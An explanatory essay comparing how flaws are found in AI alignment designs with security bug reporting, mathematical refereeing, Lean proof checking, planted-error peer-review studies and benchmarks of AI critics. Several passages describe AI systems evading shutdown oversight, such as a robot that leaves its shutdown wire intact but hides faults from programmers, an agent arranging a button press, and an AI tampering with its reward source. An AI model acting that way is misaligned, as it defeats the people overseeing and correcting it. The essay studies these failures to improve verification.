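Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, covered a harsher count by the security company VulnCheck, which found only 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. KIberblick also points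 out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither figure includes fixes that Anthropic's partners make in their own software.

The larger number still leaves a wide gap. Some of the gap is due to delay, because Anthropic had added almost two-thirds of the ledger's entries since early September. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 15 more entries were marked as fixed over those two months, while the number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Somebody else may find a flaw while its report waits for a maintainer to read it.

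The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but those findings were not necessarily all worth a maintainer's time. Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. Stenberg's figures for curl show how much difference this can make. Of 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects, he judged 5 to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and 3 not to be bugs at all. The last had the problem backwards, and only someone who understood the code could have noticed that the recommended fix would create the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

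Since 26 October, Stenberg and his colleagues have asked people to report minor curl flaws in public and have kept only serious ones private. This lets other volunteers help with the minor ones, but it also lets attackers learn about them before there is a fix.

### What an objective design lacks

An objective design is like a cipher in that one successful attack refutes the designer's claim, and the flaw is often an assumption that looked harmless. SIKE's designers thought the auxiliary points revealed nothing, and Cohen thought a world-model that tracked the memory cell would be slow.

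The main difference is that a critic of an objective design usually has no system to attack. Castryck and Decru could run their program against real keys, and Decru had not been sure the method would work until they ran it. A recovered key is also easy to check by trying to decrypt a message with it. In the diamond vault, people have no such way to check whether the AI is hiding something.

Cryptographers had also agreed in advance on what counted as a break. Each version of a cipher in NIST's contest had a target for how much computation an attacker should need, so everyone could see how much an attack had weakened it. Alignment critics rarely have a comparable scale, and even the Alignment Research Center's rules left much to judgement.

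Small models provide some of what is missing. Anyone can redo the arithmetic for the coin and the arm, which tests the 2015 formula as conclusively as a program would. Holtman ran attacks on his own simulated agent, and the debate researchers watched people play. But these tests only show that a design fails within the model, so a critic must still argue that a real system would behave the same way. The gap between the model and the real system is much smaller for ciphers. Every correct implementation of SIKE does the same calculation, so an attack on the specification works on all of them. A trained AI, by contrast, may not pursue the objective its developers gave it, as Turner's note about reward functions implies.

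Alignment proposals could attract a similar flood of bad reports, because language models can write objections to them as easily as they can write vulnerability reports. In most cases, nobody can discard the bad objections by running a test. Cohen was able to read and answer the comments in his paid thread himself. If a proposer received thousands of plausible failure stories, someone would have to think through each one, as Stenberg did with the fix that had the problem backwards.

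## Refereeing in mathematics

Anyone who doubted the attack on SIKE could run the program. A theorem about an AI's behaviour usually comes with only a written proof, so somebody has to check it by reading. Mathematicians have long checked proofs this way, and in a few studies researchers have asked them how they do it.

### What referees read

A mathematics journal usually sends a paper to a single referee, an expert who advises on whether the result is new, correct and interesting. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 87 editors and 8 people who worked for publishers, and collected about 100 referees' reports. Editors told him that checking a proof takes so long that using a second referee would usually waste effort. Refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though one interviewee once spent about six weeks on it full-time.

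Most referees don't read every line. They work out the structure of the argument and spend their time on the steps that seem new or difficult. One said they would open a 70-page paper on a well-known problem at page 37, because they had thought about the problem before and knew where the difficulty had to be. Another admitted to simply believing the second part of a 34-page paper, which seemed plausible after an excellent first part. Line Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found much the same. They compared a result with what they already knew and checked in detail mainly what surprised them.

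Andersen still thought one referee was enough for a journal. But many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a result before relying on it in their own proofs. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), which Andersen co-wrote, argues that this makes sense because experts with different backgrounds check a proof in different ways. Maillart and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why bug bounties need new people.

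Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, asked 27 editors what they expected of referees, and 13 replied. Of the 11 who answered a question about proofs, six wanted referees to check all of them in detail and five wanted them to check some. One of the six added that in practice they were happy to find a referee who checked some. On average, the editors thought that 52.3% of referees checked correctness well, with 61.3% doing so at top journals and 42.5% at middling ones. These percentages are guesses by about a dozen people, and the study did not plant errors to see how many referees would catch.

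Geist and colleagues also measured how much referees agree on whether to accept a paper, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences averaged 0.13. A mathematics conference scored 0.78, and seven conferences in theoretical computer science scored between 0.20 and 0.56. However, conference referees may admit that they did not check the details, so they could be agreeing about how interesting a paper is rather than whether it is correct.

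Mistakes also spread, because mathematicians build on published results without rechecking them. If a proof depends on 20 earlier papers, and each has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, the chance that at least one contains a serious error is about 33%, however carefully the referee reads the new paper.

### Gaps and the burden of proof

Referees find gaps far more often than outright mistakes that destroy a result. A gap is a place where the referee cannot see how the author gets from one line to the next. Every readable proof leaves out routine steps, so a gap may mean only that the author was brief or that the referee is missing something. Usually the author fills the gap, but sometimes the author tries, fails and withdraws the paper.

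Occasionally neither side can convince the other. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper they thought was wrong, but they could not find the mistake. Another editor could not get anyone to give an opinion on a paper, and learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not yet found an error.

Elizabeth Barnes was in the same position with the argument about water pipes, and because she could not fault it, the early debate rules counted it as correct. Mathematicians instead require the author to convince the referee. One editor gave authors three rounds, then rejected a paper if the referee still could not tell whether it was true. This keeps bad proofs out of the journal but also rejects some good ones, which is roughly the same tradeoff as in prover-estimator debate.

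Most of the serious errors that referees miss are found when someone, often the author, tries to use the result. Errors in a paper that nobody uses can therefore go unnoticed indefinitely.

### Kempe's chains

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe set such a region aside, coloured the rest of the map, and then put the region back. If its neighbours used all four colours, he had to free one for it.

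He did this by swapping colours along a chain. Starting from a red neighbour, he followed every connected region that was red or green and exchanged the two colours. The red neighbour turned green, and the rest of the map was still correctly coloured. This frees red unless another neighbour is red or the chain also reaches a green neighbour, which would turn red. Kempe showed that a chain joining two opposite neighbours blocks any chain of the other two colours between the remaining neighbours, so some swap always works for a region with four neighbours.

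Kempe's attempted proof of the four colour theorem failed when a region had five neighbours. Two of those neighbours might be red, and Kempe needed two colour swaps to free up red for the region. Each swap is safe by itself, but the first can recolour part of the chain of regions that the second depends on. Making both swaps can therefore leave two bordering regions the same colour.

Mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof for eleven years. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which his method fails. The map can be coloured with four colours, so it is a counterexample to a step in the proof but not to the theorem. Heawood used the sound part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are always enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the first correct proof for four colours in 1976, with the help of a computer.

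### Katz's questions to Wiles

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in June 1993. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nick Katz, one of the referees, spent that summer on the manuscript and frequently emailed Wiles to ask how particular steps worked. Wiles easily answered nearly all of the questions, but in August one of them led to a step that he could not justify, and the gap turned out to be a fundamental flaw.

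Greiffenhagen notes that Katz had missed the same problem when he listened to Wiles lecture on the proof. Katz's knowledge had hardly changed since then, but he now had to satisfy himself that each step was correct. Wiles found a way around the gap in September 1994 with Richard Taylor's help, and the corrected proof appeared in 1995.

### The referees who ran out of energy

The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. It combined about 300 pages of text with computer calculations too long to check by hand. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not certify it completely and had no energy left to try.

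The journal published the proof in 2005. Hales had already started a project to rewrite all of it, including the calculations, in a form that a computer could check. He and a large team finished in August 2014. They confirmed that the conjecture was true and the original proof was essentially right, though they had corrected errors in it.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The best known is now Lean, which appeared in 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result they build on.

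A Lean user writes the definitions, the theorem and a proof. Lean turns the proof into a long series of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each of them against fixed rules of logic. As Freer and Subramanian explain in their lecture notes *Lean* (2026), only the kernel has to be trustworthy. The proof can come from a stranger or an AI. A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through, and Lean has had such a bug. In a talk also called *Lean* (2026), Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura describes one safeguard, which is to export the proof and have a separate program check it again.

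If the kernel works, an accepted proof really does establish the formal statement from the definitions and assumptions given. Whether that statement means what its author had in mind is a different question. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's last theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

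Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed and will reject only an attempted proof.

A formal statement that is too strong to be true does no lasting damage, because nobody can prove it. One that is too weak is more dangerous because it may be easy to prove. Suppose engineers want to show that a delivery robot never interferes with its shutdown button, and they define interfering as cutting the button's wire. The proof checker Lean could then certify a robot that leaves the wire alone but hides its faults from the programmers. Contradictory assumptions are worse still. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that every agent meeting certain conditions is safe even if no agent could meet them.

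### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

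The code that did come with the papers needs careful reading. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main result. One paper, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the written results differ from their formal versions in subtle or significant ways.

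Comparing the two versions is usually easy for an expert, but some statements depend on a huge number of definitions. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. A reader would have to check around 5,600 lines of definitions to know what its formal statement means. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable for a theorem that lists every possible case, since a wrong definition would probably make the list wrong and the theorem unprovable.

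Machine checking is most useful for proofs that human readers can do little to check. Avigad and colleagues point out that nobody seriously doubted Fermat's last theorem when Anthropic's Claude wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of it in 11 days. But when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, the written proof was mostly incomprehensible. The formal version, in Lean, is the main reason there is now little doubt that the solution is correct.

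### Flaws outside the proof

Lean corresponds to the verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme. People still have to judge the world model and the safety specification. Most of the flaws critics have found in theorems about objective designs are in those two components.

| Theorem | Would a proof assistant have rejected the proof? | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 version | Yes | The theorem was false under the original definition of stability |
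| The 2015 indifference formula | No | The agent can still gain by arranging a press after bad news |
| The off-switch game | No | The robot's beliefs about the person may be wrong |
| Debate, 2018 version | No | Real debaters do not have unlimited computing power |
| Cohen's boxed agent, first version | No | The guarantee might begin only after an absurdly large number of episodes |
| Nayebi's five scores, for subagents | No | The theorem defines creating a subagent as copying all five scores |

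The error in the first row is a good argument for machine checking, since the forum's readers missed it. Formalising a proof used to be too slow for most new papers, but if Claude can formalise Fermat's last theorem in 11 days, formalising a theorem about a debate protocol should no longer take years.

The other rows show that a certificate would settle little. An objective design also lacks the protection that the classification of finite simple groups has. If a designer defines "safe" too weakly, the theorem becomes easier to prove, so a proof is no evidence that the definition was right.

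Referees of pure mathematics have little practice with flaws of this kind, because they rarely need to ask whether a theorem's assumptions hold in the world. Their methods can still help indirectly, because a formal proof has to state every assumption, which gives critics a complete list to challenge. For example, Holtman found virtual self-sabotage by questioning an assumption he needed to finish a proof. This works only if somebody tries to understand the proof. The Xena blogger could not even compile Claude's proof of Fermat's last theorem until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

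### Cohen's dispute about peer review

Three years after his paid comment thread, Michael Cohen argued with forum readers about whether journal review counts for more than open comment. He had published a paper in *AI Magazine* arguing from six assumptions that a sufficiently advanced AI with long-term plans would interfere with the source of its rewards, with catastrophic consequences. In a follow-up essay on the Alignment Forum, he told readers short of time that the paper's argument was the only peer-reviewed one that AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and that professional computer scientists had certified it as valid.

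One commenter found this misleading and said it made them doubt the argument itself. In their view, peer review shows roughly that the author is not an obvious crank and that someone in the field finds the argument interesting. Cohen answered that reviewers do aim to certify validity, even if they sometimes get it wrong, and offered to bet on a survey of computer scientists. The commenter declined because they thought academics' behaviour differed from what academics would say in a survey.

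The commenter then gave three reasons. People make mistakes all the time but journals rarely retract papers, so many published papers must contain uncorrected errors. Reviewers of computer science papers often have no code to check. Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper to other journals until one accepts it.

Cohen replied that if retractions were common, the commenter would surely have taken that as evidence against peer review too. He added that reviewers see papers before publication, so the errors they catch never lead to retractions, though he agreed that journals are too reluctant to retract. He said all science takes some things on trust, and this doesn't mean reviewers don't care about the truth. He also said a paper rejected by one journal may be valid but not interesting enough for that journal. He conceded that some journals check papers badly, and limited his claim to top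 journals.

Geist and colleagues had already run a small survey of the kind Cohen wanted, although they asked editors of mathematics journals. The editors rated the importance of checking correctness at 4.5 out of 5, and of judging whether a paper is interesting at 4.3. Cohen was probably right about what reviewers aim for, but "certified" was too strong a word, because the same editors thought that only about half of referees checked correctness well. Greiffenhagen's interviewees claimed only that peer review "adds a bit of certainty".

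Another reader praised Cohen for getting the work through peer review. The reader said this was not much of a signal on the forum, but would help in arguments with people who did not already give them the benefit of the doubt. Peer review does help there, since outsiders cannot easily tell which forum commenters know the subject.

A commenter also objected to one of the six assumptions, which is that an advanced agent will form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do. The commenter argued that such an agent could understand where its rewards come from without pursuing them, just as a monk might know that narcotics would feel better than meditation and still refuse them. Cohen thought his argument survived, because the assumption is that the agent will form these hypotheses, including ones about the origin of its rewards, and not merely that it could. But he said he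 regretted that the wording, which the journal's reviewers had let through, did not make this clear.

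## How often reviewers find errors that are known to be there

Journal reviewers missed Cohen's unclear wording, and early forum readers missed the error in the prover-estimator theorem. Nobody knows how many other flaws every reader has missed. Critics who find nothing wrong with a design usually post nothing, so a design that ten people have checked can look the same as one nobody has read. The documented cases therefore can't show what share of flaws critics find. Measuring that share requires knowing in advance where the errors are, and the simplest way to do this is to insert them deliberately.

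### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical journals have run several experiments of this kind. William Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious trial of a migraine drug with 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Two-thirds of the reviewers who replied did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In the same year, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues added eight errors to a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. Of the 221 who replied, 16% found no errors and nobody found more than five.

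Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) repeated the test with three papers. They removed the authors' names and added nine major and five minor errors to each paper, as *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* explains. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, gives the numbers of reviewers and the averages.

| Experiment | Reviewers who replied | Errors planted | Average found |
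|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt | 203 | 10 major | About 3.4 |
| Godlee | 221 | 8 | 2 |
| Schroter | 418 to 522 for each paper | 9 major | 2.6 to 3.0 |

A typical reviewer found between a quarter and a third of the errors. These counts may somewhat understate how many errors reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found one fatal error has little reason to list the rest. But reviewers also miss errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

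More reviewers would help, though less than the averages suggest. If every reviewer had a 25% chance of finding each error, two would together find 44% of the errors and ten would find 94%. But some errors are much easier to see than others. In Schroter's experiment, reviewers most often found a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed it, about twice the average rate for a major error. An extra reviewer is therefore likely to report something the others have already found.

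No one seems to have run a comparable experiment with AI objective designs, and the medical figures may not apply to them. Medical reviewers had agreed standards for checking a drug trial, which critics of objective designs mostly lack. But forum critics choose what to read and may care more about it. An experimenter could easily plant a sign error in a proof about a shutdown button. Planting a wrong target would be harder, because the experimenter would have to think of a failure that informed readers hadn't already heard of. The experiment would therefore mainly measure how often critics find errors in proofs, which are a small part of what they have found in these designs.

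### Whether training helps

Training made little difference to the number of errors reviewers found when Schroter and colleagues gave some of them a workshop and others a self-teaching package.

Other attempts to train reviewers have done no better. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* offered its reviewers a four-hour workshop, and *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* (1998) compared those who attended with similar reviewers who did not. Editors rated the later reviews of both groups about equally. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, paired new reviewers with experienced ones for their first three manuscripts, but the mentoring did not improve their reviews. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training,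 although the trials' results were inconsistent and all four had a high risk of bias from participants dropping out.

Reviewers' qualifications are also a poor guide to the quality of their reviews. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) studied 2,856 reviews by 306 people and found that neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics predicted a good review. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites other data in which a statistical background did predict better ratings, and suggests testing reviewers on manuscripts with known problems.

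Most of these studies relied on editors' ratings of reviews rather than counts of errors found, but the two are related. At *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, highly rated reviewers reported about twice as many flaws in a test manuscript as poorly rated ones. So some people are consistently better at finding errors, and a few hours of general instruction does not make the others as good. These results are not evidence that specialist knowledge doesn't help, such as the theorem that Castryck and Decru used to break SIKE.

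### Models as critics

AI developers have used planted errors to test models that criticise other models' work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had a model point out flaws in summaries, some of which people had written to be misleading. People who read the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't.

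In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into computer programs. A model trained to write critiques caught more of these bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Guijin Son and colleagues collected 83 scientific papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, found 21% of these errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. By the end of that year, Federico Bianchi and colleagues, in *To Err Is Human*, had used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for definite mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and calculations.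 Experts examined 316 of its reports and agreed with 263, or 83%. The 6% and 83% figures are not directly comparable, because the second study counted many small mistakes and the first only serious ones. The first also treated a report as wrong if it did not match the list, even though a published paper may contain unlisted errors.

*Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the answers right, for less than $3 a problem on average. The physicists had at first marked several of the correct answers wrong, then discovered that the mistakes were in their own solutions. When a model is this good, a list of known errors is no longer a reliable way to score it.

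### How TASTE tests judgement

A wrong calculation has a definite correction, and a machine-checked proof can rule such mistakes out, but critics of objective designs more often have to judge whether a problem is serious and whether an idea is worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on a judgement of this kind by showing them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

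The experts' preferences came from a long procedure:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and worked out questions that might have prompted them. The designers added some questions of their own and kept 45. The model then wrote three new proposals for each.
2. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them read each set of three.
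3. The four split into two pairs. Each pair talked through its disagreements, and each researcher then revised their own scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept two proposals as a test pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the original 166.

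Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other's preferences 53% of the time. Afterward, strongly confident researchers agreed 68% of the time with people who had not been in their discussion. At lower confidence, agreement stayed near chance.

Transcripts of the discussions show why the reviewers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count.

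To calculate the human score, Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair and checked whether the same proposal came out ahead. They left out ties, which reduced the 92 pairs of proposals to 85. For 50 of the pairs, a single other researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%. Both figures come from pairs selected for being clear, and on an ordinary pair, two experts might agree little more often than chance.

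### What the models got wrong

Only Fable 5 scored above chance by more than the margin of error, and it did so narrowly. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. The models were also biased when both proposals answered the same question: they focused on how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When the researchers removed the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

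Giving Fable 5 more time to reason raised its score from 48% to 60%. No other model improved consistently with more reasoning.

Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the results are a poor basis for ranking models. But they suggest that a model can be very capable at other work without being good at this task.

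Commenters on *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, the LessWrong version of the announcement, questioned its comparison of models with people. One pointed out that the researchers had discussed the proposals with each other and the models had not, and that without discussion the researchers had also been close to chance. The author answered that a good reasoning model should use its own thinking time at least as well as a staged discussion. But he granted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. The commenter wanted him to change the published wording, because readers would take it as proof that models lack judgement.

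Another commenter calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. This matches the procedure, which gave researchers 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them. The models had used few tokens and could not search the web. Critics spent far longer on the designs discussed earlier. Carey's objection to the off-switch game, for instance, took a paper's worth of calculations. The test shows little about what people or models could do with that much time.

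The test also measures agreement with experts rather than whether the experts were right. Nobody has carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which worked better. A larger benchmark, *SoundnessBench*, has a similar limitation. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed its 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, checked them against the papers, and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. If those reviewers miss as much as medical reviewers do, some unsound proposals will have good scores, and a model that notices their flaws will lose marks for doing so.

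Models do better on some related tasks, such as designing experiments, where the best model in *TasteVal* (2026) beat the expert baseline. They may be worse at judging their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that six models, tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, preferred their own output to better human work. This bias could not have decided a choice in TASTE, because the same model wrote both proposals. It could matter a great deal if developers asked a model to criticise its own safety design.

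### Estimating what two critics have missed

When nobody knows where the errors are, two critics who work separately can still give some idea of how many remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the first critic finds 6 flaws in a design and the second finds 5, of which 3 are on both lists. The second critic's list is a sample of the flaws, and the first critic found 3/5 of that sample. If the first critic found the same share of all the flaws, then 6 is 3/5 of the total, and the total is

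6 × 5 / 3 = 10.

Together they have found 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 different flaws, so about 2 remain unseen.

The estimate is very rough when the numbers are this small. If the critics had shared 2 flaws instead of 3, the total would be 15, with 6 unseen. If they had shared 4, it would be 7.5, with less than one unseen. If they had shared none, the formula would give no estimate, because it would divide by zero. Two reviewers as good as Godlee's, each with a 25% chance of finding each of eight errors, would find none of the same errors about 60% of the time.

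The method also assumes that the second critic is no more likely to find a flaw the first critic found than any other flaw. This assumption fails when the critics have the same training. In the next example, which uses invented figures, a design has 20 flaws, and half of them are of a kind that both critics have learned to look for.

| Kind of flaw | Number in the design | Chance that each critic finds one | First critic finds | Second critic finds | Both find |
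|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 80% | 8 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Unfamiliar | 10 | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 20 | | 9 | 9 | 6.5 |

The formula gives 9 × 9 / 6.5, or about 12.5 flaws. The critics have found 11.5 on average, so the estimate implies that only about one is left, but 8.5 actually remain. The critics' lists overlap a lot because they look in the same places, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many flaws they missed. If neither critic could see the unfamiliar flaws at all, the estimate would be exactly 10, and adding more critics of the same kind would seem to confirm it.

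For the same reason, the overlap between entries to the Alignment Research Center's contest is a poor guide to how many ideas everyone missed. Two critics from different fields can cause the opposite error. If a cryptographer and an economist each found only the kinds of flaws familiar from their own field, they would find few of the same flaws, and the estimate of missed flaws would be too high.

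Forum comments don't show how many readers found the same flaw, because a reader who notices a flaw that someone else has already posted will rarely post it again. To use the method, an organiser would have to collect each critic's full list of flaws before anyone saw the others. Bug bounties come closer to this, because researchers report privately and the companies record duplicates.

### Objections that turn out to be wrong

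The calculation so far assumes that every reported flaw is real, so mistaken objections can make a design look much worse than it is. If the two critics in the first example had each also reported 2 problems that did not exist, their lists would have 8 and 7 entries, still with 3 in common, and the estimate would rise from 10 to almost 19.

*Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* notes that reviewers miss problems in how trials report their methods and sometimes ask for inappropriate changes. In the early 1980s, two psychologists took 12 articles that leading psychology journals had published, replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted them to the same journals. Three journals detected the resubmissions. The journals rejected eight of the other nine articles, often because of "serious methodological flaws". The experiment can't show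 whether the first reviewers missed real flaws or the second reviewers saw flaws that weren't there.

Factors other than errors can also affect whether reviewers recommend rejection. In Godlee's experiment, reviewers who did not know the authors' identities found about as many errors as those who did, but their odds of recommending rejection were about half as high.

Some objections to proposed objective designs have also been doubtful. Wentworth and Lorell's argument that an agent would close the gaps in its preferences could have ended Thornley's proposal, but Petersen answered it with theorems that might not exist if Thornley had dropped the idea at once. Christiano gave up one of his own failure stories after finding that it was impossible. In both cases, somebody kept working on the question after the objection appeared.

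Adding critics increases this risk, at least if one convincing objection is enough to reject a design. Suppose each critic has a 25% chance of finding the fatal flaw in a bad design and a 5% chance of raising a convincing but mistaken objection to a good one. An adjudicator who checks every objection might dismiss 80% of the mistaken ones, but also 10% of the correct ones.

| | Chance of rejecting a bad design | Chance of rejecting a good design |
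|---|---|---|
| One critic | 25% | 5% |
| Ten critics | 94% | 40% |
| Ten critics and an adjudicator | 92% | 10% |

These figures are also invented, and are based on the assumption that the critics make mistakes independently. Critics who share a background may all find the same bad argument convincing, and an adjudicator with that background may agree with them.

False alarms are even harder to count than missed flaws. Someone may discover a missed flaw when they use the design, but people rarely go back to a design they have abandoned. If a proposer abandons an idea while it is still in a private draft because of one mistaken comment, neither the idea nor the comment becomes public.
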